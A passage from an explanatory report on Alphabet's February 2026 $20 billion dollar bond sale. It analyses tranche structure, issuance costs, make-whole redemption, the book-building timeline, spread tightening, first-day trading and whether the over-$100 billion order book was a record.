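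Alphabet also had little cost reason to stop at 20 years if it was willing to pay 5.50%. Going from 10 years to 20 raised the coupon by 0.70 percentage points, from 4.80% to 5.50%. At most 0.12 points of that came from Alphabet's spread, so most of it reflects much higher Treasury yields at 20 years. Going from 20 to 30 years added just 0.15 points, or $2.25 million a year on $1.5 billion of debt.

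Demand could also explain the sizes. Alphabet may have wanted to sell more 20-year bonds but found too few buyers at 75 basis points. The final terms fit either explanation, because each tranche's size depends on both what the borrower wants to sell and what investors will buy.

Alphabet's August dollar bond sale gives some support to the idea that the market is deepest at 10 and 30 years. Alphabet sold $4.5 billion at each of those maturities, more than at any other, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). But it also sold $3 billion of 20-year bonds, twice the size of February's 2046 tranche, so its 20-year tranches are not always that small.

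The three longest tranches raised 36% of the money but account for 43% of the yearly interest and almost half of the $123 million that Alphabet pays above Treasury yields. Without them, the average maturity would have been under seven years. The 2056 and 2066 bonds contribute most of the average maturity.

### What the sale cost

Alphabet received about $19.85 billion for bonds with a face value of $20 billion. Most of the difference, about $150 million or 0.75%, arose because investors paid slightly less than face value and the underwriters kept a fee. Legal and other costs were small by comparison.

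The banks' fee normally rises with maturity because long bonds are harder to sell and riskier for a bank to hold. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* for its 2020 dollar bonds lists a fee of 0.350% for the five-year bonds, 0.375% for the seven-year and 0.400% for the ten-year. The banks earned $9 million on the $2.25 billion of ten-year bonds.

In its accounts, Alphabet reports effective interest rates of 3.93% to 5.84% for the 2026 bonds, which it calculates from the money it received and the payments it has promised. The lowest rate almost certainly belongs to the bonds due in 2029 and the highest to those due in 2066. Putting those rates into the price formula gives an estimate of what Alphabet kept for each $100 of face value.

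| | 2029 bonds | 2066 bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | 3.700% | 5.750% |
| Yield to the buyer | 3.829% | 5.794% |
| Effective rate for Alphabet | 3.93% | 5.84% |
| Price the buyer paid | 99.64 | 99.32 |
| Amount Alphabet kept | about 99.36 | about 98.6 |
| Cost of selling | about 0.28 | about 0.7 |

The cost of selling the 2066 bonds was more than twice as high as for the 2029 bonds, but it added only about 5 basis points to Alphabet's yearly rate, compared with 10 for the 2029 bonds, because it is spread over 40 years instead of three. Frequent short-term borrowing therefore costs more than the interest alone, since the company pays the banks again each time it replaces the debt.

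The estimate for the 2066 bonds is the less precise of the two. Alphabet rounds its effective rates to two decimal places, which can throw off the estimated price of a 40-year bond by almost 0.1.

Other figures in the accounts are consistent with a total of about $150 million for the dollar bonds. The discounts and issue costs that Alphabet had yet to charge against profit rose by $264 million in the quarter, across bonds in all three currencies. The dollar bonds made up 64% of the new debt and, at $150 million, would account for about 57% of that increase. The lower share makes sense because the sterling bonds were longer on average and included the 100-year tranche.

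Alphabet will record the $150 million fee gradually, as extra interest over the lives of the bonds. This raises the average cost of the debt from 4.80% to about 4.9%, about the same effect as if Treasury yields had been a tenth of a point higher that afternoon. The fee would matter a lot in choosing between banks, but it hardly affects whether borrowing was a good idea.

### Changing the terms or repaying early

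All seven tranches pay a fixed rate. Alphabet issued them under a master contract, called an indenture, from February 2016. The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company is the trustee, which acts for the bondholders. Holders of a majority of a tranche can agree to amend many of its terms, and this binds the other holders. But postponing a payment, cutting the interest or reducing the amount owed requires the consent of every holder affected.

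Alphabet can also repay its fixed-rate bonds before they mature, but a make-whole clause protects investors by setting a high price for early repayment. Without the clause, if interest rates fell, Alphabet could repay the 5.75% bonds and borrow again more cheaply, while investors would have to reinvest at the lower rate.

The three-year sterling note shows how such a clause works. Until a month before it matures, Alphabet must pay the greater of two amounts, plus any interest owed so far:

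1. the full face value
2. the present value of all remaining payments, discounted at the yield on a comparable UK government bond plus 10 basis points

Alphabet can repay the note at face value in the last month before it matures. Dollar bonds usually have similar clauses that use a Treasury yield, and the final period for repayment at face value tends to be longer for bonds with longer maturities.

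Here is how the formula might work for the 2066 bonds, assuming a margin of 15 basis points. Suppose that in February 2036 the 30-year Treasury yields 4%, and that investors want a spread of 83 basis points on Alphabet's 30-year debt, as they did in 2026. The bonds have 60 half-yearly payments left. The make-whole calculation discounts them at 4.15%, while the market discounts them at 4.83%:

make-whole price: 2.875 × (1 − 1.02075⁻⁶⁰) / 0.02075 + 100 × 1.02075⁻⁶⁰ = 127.3

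market price: 2.875 × (1 − 1.02415⁻⁶⁰) / 0.02415 + 100 × 1.02415⁻⁶⁰ = 114.5

Alphabet would have to pay $127.30 to retire a bond that trades at $114.50. Replacing it with a new bond at 4.83% would save interest worth only $14.50 in today's money, so redemption would be a clear loss. The redemption price exceeds the market price because the clause discounts the payments at close to the government's rate, as though Alphabet's debt carried almost no risk.

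If rates rise instead, the first amount applies. With the Treasury at 6% and the same spread, the bonds would trade at about 86, but Alphabet would still owe 100 to redeem them. It would do better to buy them in the secondary market.

Alphabet is therefore unlikely to use the clause to save money. The clause is useful because it lets the company redeem a particular bond at short notice, for example if a merger or reorganisation required it. Alphabet also gained no reason to refinance in 2026, as the 2066 bonds it sold in August carried a coupon of 6.500%. At the end of March, the combined market value of its notes was already only about 94% of their face value, partly because the oldest ones pay so little interest, and redeeming any of them would have cost at least 100%.

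## How did the sale grow from $15 billion to $20 billion in a day?

Large US companies usually sell investment-grade bonds in a single day, and nobody knows the final price when the day starts. In a process called book-building, the bookrunners suggest a spread, investors respond with orders, and the bookrunners use those orders to judge how much the company can borrow and how cheaply. Alphabet's bookrunners announced the final size and spreads less than three hours after the first press report of a $15 billion target.

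### How a one-day sale works

Early in the morning, the issuer and its banks decide whether to go ahead. The issuer wants a calm market with few competing sales, and it can wait if it doesn't need the money urgently. On 17 February two or three borrowers waited, according to Jiang (2026), who reports daily on new US bonds. The banks earn their fee only if a sale happens, but a failed one would embarrass them. Investors want enough notice to study the borrower and find the cash, which takes little time with a company as familiar as Alphabet.

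The bookrunners then announce the maturities and the initial price talk, which is the first spread they suggest. The drug company Amgen started its 30-year bonds that day at "T+125 area", or about 125 basis points above Treasuries. An issuer would like a lower spread, but its bookrunners want one wide enough to bring in orders quickly. Investors also like a wide spread, though they know it will probably shrink.

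Orders come in over the next few hours. Some investors will take the bonds at any reasonable spread, while others set a minimum, such as ordering $50 million only if the spread is at least 100 basis points. Bookrunners rarely fill every order in full, so investors have a reason to ask for more than they want. The bookrunners need to know how many orders would remain at a lower spread, and the issuer wants enough of them to bargain for one.

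When the book is large enough, the bookrunners issue guidance, a revised and usually lower spread. The three parties' interests differ most at this stage. The issuer wants the lowest spread that will still sell all the bonds. Investors can cut or cancel their orders if the spread goes too low. The bookrunners work for the issuer, but they will need the same investors for the next company's sale. Amgen's bookrunners cut the 30-year spread to 97 basis points, and orders fell from a peak of $6.6 billion to $4.0 billion, still more than five times the $750 million on sale.

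At launch, the bookrunners fix the size and spread, but the yield isn't set until pricing. In the meantime, the issuer hopes Treasury yields will fall, investors hope they will rise, and the bookrunners mainly want nothing to disturb the orders they have already counted.

The bookrunners then allot the bonds. Issuers tend to prefer insurers and pension funds that will keep the bonds, because heavy selling on the first day would push the price down and make the next sale harder. Bookrunners also want buyers who will keep the bonds, but they want to reward good clients too. Investors want to receive the amount they actually need, and some hope to resell at a quick profit.

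Money and bonds change hands at settlement. Alphabet's sale settled after four business days, compared with two for Amgen's, five for Barclays' and ten for that of Howmet, an aerospace manufacturer. The issuer wants its cash and investors want their bonds. The underwriters have promised to buy the whole issue themselves, so they want every buyer to pay.

### The timeline of 9 February

Alphabet had good reasons to sell that Monday. It had published its results the previous Wednesday, and technology shares were rising. According to Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026), the US Treasury was due to sell $125 billion of notes and bonds from Tuesday to Thursday, and a jobs report was due on Wednesday and inflation figures on Friday. Any of these could have moved yields during a sale later that week.

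| New York time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:30 | Before 15:30 | Alphabet announces a sale in up to seven parts |
| 10:30 | 15:30 | Bloomberg reports a target of about $15 billion and initial talk of about 120 basis points on the 2066 bonds |
| 12:49 | 17:49 | A market bulletin puts orders above $100 billion, citing Bloomberg |
| 13:11 | 18:11 | MNI lists the launch at $20 billion, with 95 basis points on the 2066 bonds |
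| Probably mid-afternoon | Probably about 20:00 | The bookrunners set the yields |
| 16:45 | 21:45 | Bloomberg reports that Alphabet has raised $20 billion |

These are the times of the reports, so each event happened at or before the time shown. The 12:49 entry comes from *Bond Market Update* (2026), which mistakenly counted the 100-year sterling bond as part of the same sale. The entry shows when the $100 billion figure was circulating but does not independently confirm it.

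MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026) is stamped 18:11, without a time zone. The time appears to be UTC, because the bulletin's web address includes a Unix timestamp, a count of seconds since the start of 1970, which converts to 18:11:59 UTC. It is unlikely to be New York time, because MNI would then have listed the launch almost an hour and a half after Bloomberg reported the finished sale.

Newsquawk gives the same order of events: a seven-part sale, then a size of up to $15 billion, then an increase to $20 billion after bids exceeded $100 billion. Bloomberg had described the target as "about" $15 billion. The difference is small, but "up to" would make $15 billion a maximum, which Alphabet then exceeded by a third.

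Treasury prices slipped after Alphabet announced the sale. Large corporate bond sales often push Treasury prices down, since some buyers sell Treasuries to pay for the new bonds and banks sell them to hedge. Prices ended the day about where they had started, so the dip had little effect on Alphabet's borrowing cost.

The time of pricing is inferred from the Treasury yields behind the seven tranches, which are all within half a basis point of Newsquawk's closing figures. For the 2066 bonds, the Treasury yield is 4.844%, against a close of 4.848% for the 30-year Treasury, so the 30-year Treasury was almost certainly the benchmark for these 40-year bonds.

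### What 25 basis points were worth

The spread on the 2066 bonds fell from about 120 basis points to 95. On $1.75 billion, those 25 basis points save Alphabet about $4.4 million a year:

1,750 × 0.0025 = 4.375

Over 40 years that adds up to $175 million, but most of the saving comes far in the future. Discounting each half-year's $2.1875 million at the bonds' yield of 5.794% gives its value on the day of the sale, in millions of dollars:

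2.1875 × (1 − 0.1018) / 0.02897 = 67.8

The saving was therefore worth about $68 million, or 3.9% of the tranche's face value. Bloomberg Law reported initial price talk only for the 2066 bonds. If spreads on the other six tranches had also tightened by 25 basis points, Alphabet would save $50 million a year on the whole $20 billion, but spreads on shorter bonds do not always tighten by the same amount as those on long ones.

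The $68 million compares the final spread with an opening offer that almost nobody expected to last. Bookrunners start wide because a spread that is too wide is much easier to correct than one that is too narrow. They can lower a wide spread as orders come in, but if a narrow one attracts few orders, they have to raise it in public, and investors who were willing to buy start to wonder what the others have noticed. A wide opening spread also draws in investors who would ignore a sale that looked expensive, and a growing book reassures those who are still undecided.

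The sales of 17 February show how much tightening was usual at the time. The table lists one or two tranches from each borrower in Jiang's report that sold ordinary senior bonds, along with Alphabet's 2066 bonds.

| Borrower | Maturity | Initial talk | Final spread | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amgen | 5 years | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Amgen | 30 years | 125 | 97 | 28 |
| Barclays | 11 years | 140 | 115 | 25 |
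| Howmet | 3 years | 70 | 43 | 27 |
| Eastman Chemical | 5 years | 115 | 92 | 23 |
| Camden Property Trust | 10 years | 110 | 85 | 25 |
| **Alphabet (9 February)** | **40 years** | **about 120** | **95** | **about 25** |

All of that day's twelve senior tranches that began with a fixed rate tightened, by 23 to 30 basis points and by 27 on average. Around the time of Alphabet's sale, Mizuho, Santander UK and Banco BPM sold euro bonds at a similar 25 to 30 basis points below their initial guidance, according to BondbloX's *Brazil BNP Alphabet and Others Price Bonds*.

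Alphabet's tightening of 25 basis points was therefore ordinary, perhaps slightly below average, despite the size of its order book. An issuer with weak demand would have got less tightening, so some of the $68 million does depend on investor demand. But the tightening is not evidence that investors wanted Alphabet's bonds more than Amgen's or Camden's.

### More money or a lower spread

A company with plenty of orders can sell the planned amount at a lower spread, or sell more bonds at a higher one. Its bookrunners estimate how many orders would remain at each spread.

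| Spread (basis points) | Orders that remain ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 120 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 95 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 1.6 |
| 85 | 0.8 |

The company could sell its $1 billion at 90 basis points, or $1.5 billion at 95. All buyers of a tranche get the same spread, so selling the extra $500 million also raises the spread on the first $1 billion. The annual cost of the spread rises from $9 million to $14.25 million. The extra $500 million therefore adds $5.25 million a year, or 105 basis points, although buyers receive only 95.

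Neither choice uses up all the demand in the book. If the bookrunners sold bonds to every investor willing to pay the price, nobody would be left to buy in the secondary market the next morning, and the price would probably fall.

Alphabet borrowed $5 billion more than the target reported that morning and paid about 25 basis points less on its longest bonds than the morning's figures indicated. At the average coupon of 4.80%, the extra $5 billion costs about $240 million a year in interest. The larger sale may also have kept the spread on the other $15 billion slightly higher. If a $15 billion sale could have priced 3 basis points lower, for example, the increase cost Alphabet another $4.5 million a year, which is small relative to its capital spending.

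Issuers also commonly get both a larger sale and a lower spread. Camden, which owns apartment buildings, raised its sale on 17 February from $400 million to $600 million while its spread fell by 25 basis points. Its sale grew by half, compared with a third for Alphabet. Alphabet's increase was unusual in its scale, since the additional $5 billion was larger than any of the six sales that Jiang recorded that day.

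### The new-issue concession

A better test of a sale is to compare the new bonds with the same company's existing ones. Suppose a company's old ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 60 basis points and it sells new ten-year bonds at 64. The extra 4 basis points of yield are the new-issue concession, which costs the company $400,000 a year on $1 billion of bonds. Investors could buy the old bonds instead, so a company that wants to sell a large amount in one day often has to offer extra yield.

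The old and new bonds rarely mature at the same time, so analysts have to adjust for the difference. Jiang started with Amgen's existing bonds due in 2053, which traded at a spread of 95 basis points, and added 2 for the three extra years on the new 2056 bonds, which gave a fair spread of 97. The new bonds priced at 97, so the concession was zero. At the initial talk of 125 it would have been 28 basis points, which shows that the opening offer was a poor guide to what Amgen expected to pay.

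Such estimates depend heavily on the adjustment. For Eastman's five-year bonds, Jiang started from a bond due in 2034 and assumed that chemical companies pay 35 basis points more to borrow for ten years than for five. This gave a fair spread of 87 basis points and a concession of 5. But Jiang put the usual difference at 35 to 50 basis points, and at 50 the same method gives a fair spread of 78 and a concession of 14.

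Borrowers in general were paying investors very little extra yield to buy new bonds. Jiang estimated concessions of −2 to 5 basis points on the Amgen, Barclays, Howmet and Eastman tranches. A negative concession means that buyers accepted a lower yield than existing bonds offered. Golden reported in *EU Credit Weekly* that the average concession in Europe was about zero in the week of Alphabet's sale.

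MNI's launch bulletin doesn't list the concession, or extra yield, on Alphabet's bonds. Their early trading gives a rough indication of it, because a new bond with a generous spread tends to rise in price until the extra yield is gone.

### The first days of trading

All seven tranches had risen in price by the next day, according to *Alphabet Launches Bonds in Sterling, Swiss Francs Amid Huge Demand* (Miller, 2026). But BondbloX's *US Retail Sales Miss Expectations Alphabet Intesa ENBD and Others Price Bonds* reported that Treasury yields fell by 4 to 5 basis points that Tuesday after US retail sales came in flat. A fall of that size would raise the price of the 2066 bonds by about 0.7 points even if investors' opinion of Alphabet had not changed.

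The spreads separate the two effects. *New Issue Performance 200226* (Bysouth, 2026) compares the spreads and prices of recent bonds at issue and on 20 February, 11 days after Alphabet's sale. Prices are per $100 of face value.

| Matures | Change in spread (basis points) | Price at sale | Price on 20 February | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | −5.0 | 99.64 | 99.95 | 0.31 |
| 2031 | −3.2 | 99.67 | 100.26 | 0.59 |
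| 2033 | −3.9 | 99.43 | 100.41 | 0.98 |
| 2036 | −4.9 | 99.80 | 101.16 | 1.37 |
| 2046 | −1.4 | 99.48 | 101.40 | 1.92 |
| 2056 | +0.3 | 99.66 | 101.65 | 1.99 |
| 2066 | 0.0 | 99.32 | 101.53 | 2.21 |

The longest bonds gained most in price, although their spreads hardly moved. Buyers of the seven tranches had a combined paper profit of about $260 million, of which only about $30 million came from narrower spreads. Nearly all the rest came from lower Treasury yields, which would have raised the price of any other long, fixed-rate dollar bond.

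The spreads on Alphabet's bonds narrowed by an average of just under 3 basis points, weighted by size. If the whole change was a concession that disappeared once trading began, Alphabet overpaid by about $5.5 million a year, nearly all of it on bonds of up to ten years. The 30- and 40-year bonds showed no sign of a concession.

This is only a rough estimate, because spreads also move with the market. According to *IG US Credit Weekly* (Conn, 2026), US investment-grade spreads widened by about 1 basis point in the week to 20 February, so Alphabet's shorter bonds did somewhat better than average. They also did better than the bonds Thermo Fisher sold the same day, by about 4 basis points at five years and 2 at seven and ten years. At 20 years, Thermo Fisher's did slightly better.

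By contrast, spreads widened on the bonds Oracle had sold a week before Alphabet's. By 20 February they were up 13 basis points on Oracle's 2036 bonds and 26 on its 2066 bonds. The price of the 2066 bonds had fallen from 99.81 to 99.10 even though Treasury yields were lower, while buyers of Alphabet's 40-year bonds were ahead by more than 2%.

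## What does a $100 billion order book measure, and was this one a record?

An order book adds up what investors ask for over a few hours, not cash they have set aside, and they often ask for more than they want. Alphabet's order book passed $100 billion but was not a record. Oracle's had peaked at a record $129 billion a week earlier, according to Smith and Gambale in *Alphabet looks to raise about US$15 bil from US bond sale*. Oracle's bonds lost value after their sale despite the larger order book.

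### Why investors ask for too much

Placing an order costs an investor almost nothing, because there is no deposit and no money changes hands until settlement. Orders are also conditional on the final price, according to *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* (2020), a report by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. *Orderbook demand for corporate bonds* (Krebbers, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) explains that investors in the euro market can change their orders until the book closes, and that backing out is a breach of contract only after that.

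If 50 funds each want $20 million of bonds from a $1 billion sale, demand equals supply. But if each fund expects to get only a fifth of its order, it asks for $100 million. The order book then totals $5 billion, the bookrunners give each fund a fifth of its order, and each gets the $20 million it wanted. The cover ratio, which is orders divided by bonds sold, is 5, even though the funds wanted only $1 billion of bonds in total.

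The table shows this case and three variations, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| What the funds do | Number of funds | Order per fund | Book | Cover ratio | Each fund receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for what they want | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Expect a fifth of their order | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 20 |
| Expect a tenth of their order | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Expect a fifth, but 20 funds stay away | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 3 | 33.3 |

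The book grows tenfold over the first three rows, but every fund wants and gets the same amount. In the last row, the 30 remaining funds together want $600 million, so the sale is $400 million too large, yet its cover ratio is still 3. Each fund receives $13.3 million more than it wanted and will probably sell the surplus, which would push the price down.

If investors on average ask for m times what they want, then:

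real demand / bonds sold = cover ratio / m

With a cover ratio of 5, real demand is two and a half times the bonds on sale if investors ordered twice what they wanted (m = 2), and equal to the bonds on sale if they ordered five times what they wanted (m = 5). Nobody outside a sale knows m, and the bookrunners can only estimate it from each investor's past behavior.

When real demand exceeds supply, inflated orders can keep growing. Suppose 75 funds want $20 million each. If they all ask for $100 million, each gets $13.3 million. If they foresee this and ask for $150 million, the book rises from $7.5 billion to $11.25 billion and each still gets $13.3 million. *Investor demand in syndicated bond issuances* (Hillebrand, Mravlak and Schwendner, 2022) describes how this can happen within a single sale. When bookrunners quickly lower the spread, investors take it as a sign that others have placed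 large orders, and raise their own again.

News about the book can have the same effect. The Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, asked banks to keep the size of the book private until it closed in its *Guidelines for New Issue Transactions in Fixed Income* (2015). During Alphabet's sale, the $100 billion figure was circulating among traders about 20 minutes before MNI listed the final terms.

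The main deterrent to over-ordering is the risk of receiving more bonds than the investor wants. In 2019 the oil company Saudi Aramco sold $12 billion of bonds after orders had reached $100 billion at one point, a cover ratio of more than 8. The bonds then fell below their issue price, and GlobalCapital's *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide* attributed the fall to inflated orders.

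Selling bonds in several tranches can also inflate the order book. An insurer that wants $50 million of either the 2056 or the 2066 bonds can order $50 million of each, and both orders count towards the total. Alphabet's sale had seven tranches, so there were many opportunities for such double counting.

### How common is order inflation?

Some regulators treat inflated orders as misconduct. *G.N. 6932* (2021), from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, requires banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that orders represent "bona fide demand" and to question unusual orders, such as one out of proportion to the client's finances. The rules took effect in August 2022, but they apply only to work done in Hong Kong, so they could have covered only a small part of Alphabet's book.

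In the European Union, a bank may have to report an investor who asks for more bonds than it wants. But banks don't like reporting their own clients, so only an order larger than the investor's entire funds is likely to lead to a report, according to GlobalCapital's *Can the EU abolish supply and demand?* During one sale, France's debt office directly asked short-term traders to place sensible orders, according to GlobalCapital's *Tackling inflated orders is everyone's duty*.

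Some regulators told IOSCO that inflated orders "were not common" in their markets. Hillebrand and colleagues also found no significant inflation when they examined 11,935 orders from 97 bond sales by the euro area's two rescue funds between 2014 and 2020. They reasoned that if investors were inflating their orders, the biggest books would consist of unusually large orders. Instead, the size of the book depended mostly on the number of orders, with a correlation of 87%, compared with 61% for average order size.

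That is good evidence that large books can reflect broad interest, but it doesn't rule out inflated orders at Alphabet. A correlation of 61% still means orders tended to be larger in bigger books, which is what inflated orders would produce. Orders for the rescue funds' bonds came to only 2.1 times the amount sold, so investors could expect to get nearly half of what they asked for. Alphabet's investors could expect about a fifth, which gave them more reason to exaggerate.

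### From the peak book to the final book

Some orders disappear when the bookrunners lower the opening spread, as Amgen's did. Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, measured this loss for 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds from October 2019 to December 2023. The average book peaked at $3.4 billion, and the average peak cover ratio was 4.4. The bookrunners then cut the average spread from 159 basis points to 134, and 18.6% of the orders disappeared.

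On average, each basis point cost a bond about 0.79% of its orders. If Alphabet's investors behaved the same way, a cut of 25 basis points would have reduced a $100 billion book to about $80 billion:

100 × (1 − 0.0079 × 25) ≈ 80

The final cover ratio would then have been about 4. This is a rough estimate, partly because only the 2066 bonds have a reported opening spread. Hotchkiss and colleagues also found that larger bonds lose fewer orders per basis point, which would have left Alphabet with more than $80 billion of orders. But when Amgen sold bonds eight days later, its 30-year bonds lost 39% of their orders as the spread fell by 28 basis points. At that rate, Alphabet would have kept about $65 billion of orders.

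Alphabet's peak cover ratio of just over 5 ("five times oversubscribed") looks fairly ordinary against the same data, because most investment-grade sales produce similar numbers. However, it is harder to find five times the orders for a $20 billion sale than for the average bond in the sample, which raised $859 million.

A high cover ratio can even be a sign that banks are nervous. Hotchkiss and colleagues found exceptionally high cover ratios in the Covid-19 crisis of early 2020, even though companies had to sell their bonds unusually cheaply. They attribute this to bookrunners offering wider spreads to build a larger reserve of orders, because a few cancellations could move prices a lot. When demand is more dependable, bookrunners can manage with a smaller book.

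### Who gets the bonds

The example above assumed that every fund receives the same share of its order, but in practice bookrunners choose how much each fund gets. These allocations are valuable because new bonds usually rise a little in price when trading begins. Nikolova, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Institutional Allocations in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, used insurers' trades from 2002 to 2014 to study who benefits. They estimated that investors made $41 billion in first-day profits on the bonds they received. Insurers that had probably helped the banks judge the price tended to earn more, but past trading mattered more than this help.

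Mutual funds show a similar pattern. *The performance of corporate bond mutual funds*, a study based on funds' returns, suggests that banks repeatedly give underpriced bonds to fund companies they have close underwriting relationships with. Those companies then pass the bonds to their funds that did badly the year before.

Investors may therefore place orders for reasons that have little to do with the borrower. Some want a quick profit, and others may want to stay on good terms with the bank before the next sale. These orders count towards the total in the same way as an order from a pension fund that plans to hold Alphabet's bonds until 2066.

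Bookrunners can see who placed each order, and they don't treat every large book as strong. When they doubt the demand, they sometimes "overallocate", promising investors more bonds than the company is selling. They must then buy the missing bonds in the secondary market, which supports the price.

*Syndicate Structure, Primary Allocations, and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) examines this practice in 5,573 bonds from March 2010 to March 2018. The median bond went to 91 investors, and the median allotment of an investment-grade bond was $6.7 million. Banks overallocated investment-grade bonds by an average of 1.4%, and speculative-grade bonds, where demand is less certain, by 4.9%.

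Two days after they were sold, investment-grade bonds that banks had overallocated by more than 2% traded an average of 0.27% above their issue price, compared with 0.37% for the rest. The figures for speculative-grade bonds were 0.87% and 1.5%. The overallocated bonds rose less even though the banks were buying them, so the banks were right to suspect weak demand. A later version of the research, *Overallocation and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings* (2022), found that institutions tended to sell these bonds and that small investors took a larger part in the trading.

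Almost every corporate bond sale attracts more orders than there are bonds, so the banks must have relied on more than oversubscription. They know which investors placed orders, what spread each wanted and how quickly investors withdrew them, but the public usually learns only the total.

### What the total can still tell investors

Even an inflated book contains some information. Krebbers and colleagues studied 1,846 euro bonds from 408 Western European companies between 2001 and 2020. Companies with larger books paid a lower spread relative to their existing bonds and returned to the market sooner. These were final books, which European banks normally disclose after pricing.

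But demand was also higher for bonds that paid wider spreads. A large book may therefore mean the bonds were cheap, not that investors thought the borrower was especially safe. Comparing cover ratios makes most sense for similar borrowers offering similar spreads at about the same time.

Trading after the sale also helps show how much demand was left over. By 20 February, spreads had narrowed by just under 3 basis points on average, and not at all on the 30- and 40-year bonds. If Alphabet's final book was about $80 billion, the bookrunners turned away about $60 billion of orders at the final spreads. If investors had still wanted that many bonds, their bids the next morning should have pushed spreads down sharply.

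So most of the unfilled orders probably did not reflect firm demand at a slightly higher price. Some investors may still have wanted all the bonds they ordered. It is hard to buy a large amount of one bond in the secondary market, and an investor who missed out on Alphabet's bonds could wait for the next technology company to borrow.

### What is known about Alphabet's book

The only reliable figure is that orders peaked at more than $100 billion, and it comes from unnamed people close to the sale. The Bloomberg and Reuters reports give neither the final size of the order book nor a split by tranche, which is normal for a US sale. According to Krebbers and colleagues, American banks usually share such figures only by word of mouth, because publishing them would mean registering them with the regulator and adding them to the offering documents. Without a split, outsiders can't tell whether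 the orders were mainly for the three-year bonds or the 40-year ones.

The figure also dates from before the sale grew. Smith (2026), in *Strong Demand for Alphabet's High-Grade US Dollar Bond Sale*, reported more than $100 billion of orders just before 1 p.m. in New York, when people with direct knowledge of the sale still expected Alphabet to raise about $15 billion. The cover ratio was then at least 6.7, and it fell to 5 when Alphabet increased the sale to $20 billion, although no investor had withdrawn an order.

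Several websites give higher totals. *Alphabet's century pound bond draws highest bids in $20 billion multi-currency offering* (2026) puts demand at $100–140 billion, but it wrongly treats the sterling bonds as part of the $20 billion. The $140 billion figure probably comes from a currency mix-up. The Australian Financial Review republished Smith's Bloomberg story and converted the US$100 billion into 141 billion Australian dollars, and a summary attached to a copy of that article gives "over $140 billion in orders" without specifying the currency.

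MarketMinute's *Alphabet's $20 Billion 'AI War Chest' Ignites Bond Market* (2026) puts the order book at $110 billion. That is consistent with the reported "more than $100 billion", but no report with sources close to the sale confirms it. The higher figure would raise the cover ratio only from 5 to 5.5.

### How it compares with earlier sales

The table compares Alphabet's sale with other large dollar sales, in billions of dollars. The figures for Oracle's first sale come from Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025), and those for Meta's sale come from Treasury & Risk's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom with Bond Sale* (2025). Smith and Gambale give the figures for Oracle's second sale and Alphabet's November sale. The figures for CVS Health, a pharmacy and insurance company that borrowed to buy the insurer Aetna, come from Bloomberg's *Meta's Jumbo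 Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025).

| Sale | Size | Orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS Health, 2018 (takeover) | 40 | 120 | 3.0 |
| Oracle, September 2025 | 18 | nearly 88 | 4.9 |
| Meta, October 2025 | 30 | about 125 | 4.2 |
| Alphabet, November 2025 | 17.5 | about 90 | 5.1 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | 25 | 129 | 5.2 |
| **Alphabet, February 2026** | **20** | **over 100** | **over 5.0** |

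The two Oracle totals and Alphabet's February total are peaks. The other three probably are too, since the press usually reports the peak.

Takeovers have led to larger bond sales than CVS's. Verizon sold $49 billion in 2013 to help buy out Vodafone's share of their wireless business, and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev sold $46 billion in 2016 to help buy SABMiller. CVS held the record for orders until Meta's sale, so neither sale can have drawn more.

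Alphabet's cover ratio hardly changed between November and February, because the sale was 14% larger and the reported orders were at least 11% higher. Investors ordered more Alphabet bonds three months after the last sale, which is a good sign for a company that planned to borrow often, but the order book doesn't show that they had become more eager to buy.

The five technology sales all had cover ratios between 4.2 and 5.2, although the companies' finances were very different. S&P rated Alphabet AA+, while Oracle's ratings were in the middle of the BBB range. The ratios were probably similar because bookrunners chose opening spreads wide enough to fill each book, and investors scaled up their orders, expecting to get about a fifth of what they asked for. If the cover ratio measured how safe investors thought a borrower was, Alphabet's would have been far higher.

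Oracle's record order book had other causes as well. Its 40-year bonds paid a spread of 195 basis points, about twice as much as Alphabet's. Oracle had just announced that it would raise about $25 billion from shares and did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). Some investors had expected it to borrow $40 billion to $60 billion during the year. Oracle would now have less debt than they had expected, and this sale was perhaps their only chance to buy new Oracle bonds that year.

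Orders for Oracle's September bond sale reached almost five times the amount sold, but the bonds weakened afterwards as investors worried about the company's debt. Oracle paid a spread of 137 basis points on its 40-year bonds in that sale. Less than five months later, it had to pay 58 basis points more.

### In what sense was it a record?

Alphabet's February sale was a record only for Alphabet. It was the company's largest dollar bond sale until August 2026, when it sold $25 billion. Its order book was larger than the one for Alphabet's November sale but smaller than those for sales by CVS, Meta and Oracle. Oracle had sold $25 billion of bonds a week earlier, and it received at least a fifth more orders than Alphabet if Alphabet's book was close to $100 billion.

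Bloomberg's reporters accurately described the dollar sale's order book as "one of the biggest order books of all time", not as a record, in a story published by Bloomberg Law. Some of the confusion about whether it was a record may come from Alphabet's sales the next day, which did set records in the much smaller sterling and Swiss franc markets. The sterling sale also drew record demand, according to Swissinfo, and orders for its 100-year bond came to nearly ten times the £1 billion on offer.

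## What did the demand show about investors' appetite for AI debt?

Investors were willing to lend Alphabet very large sums for up to 40 years, at spreads close to those of other big, highly rated companies. It is much harder to tell what they thought about AI, because they could have bought the bonds for at least four reasons, only one of which depends on AI making money.

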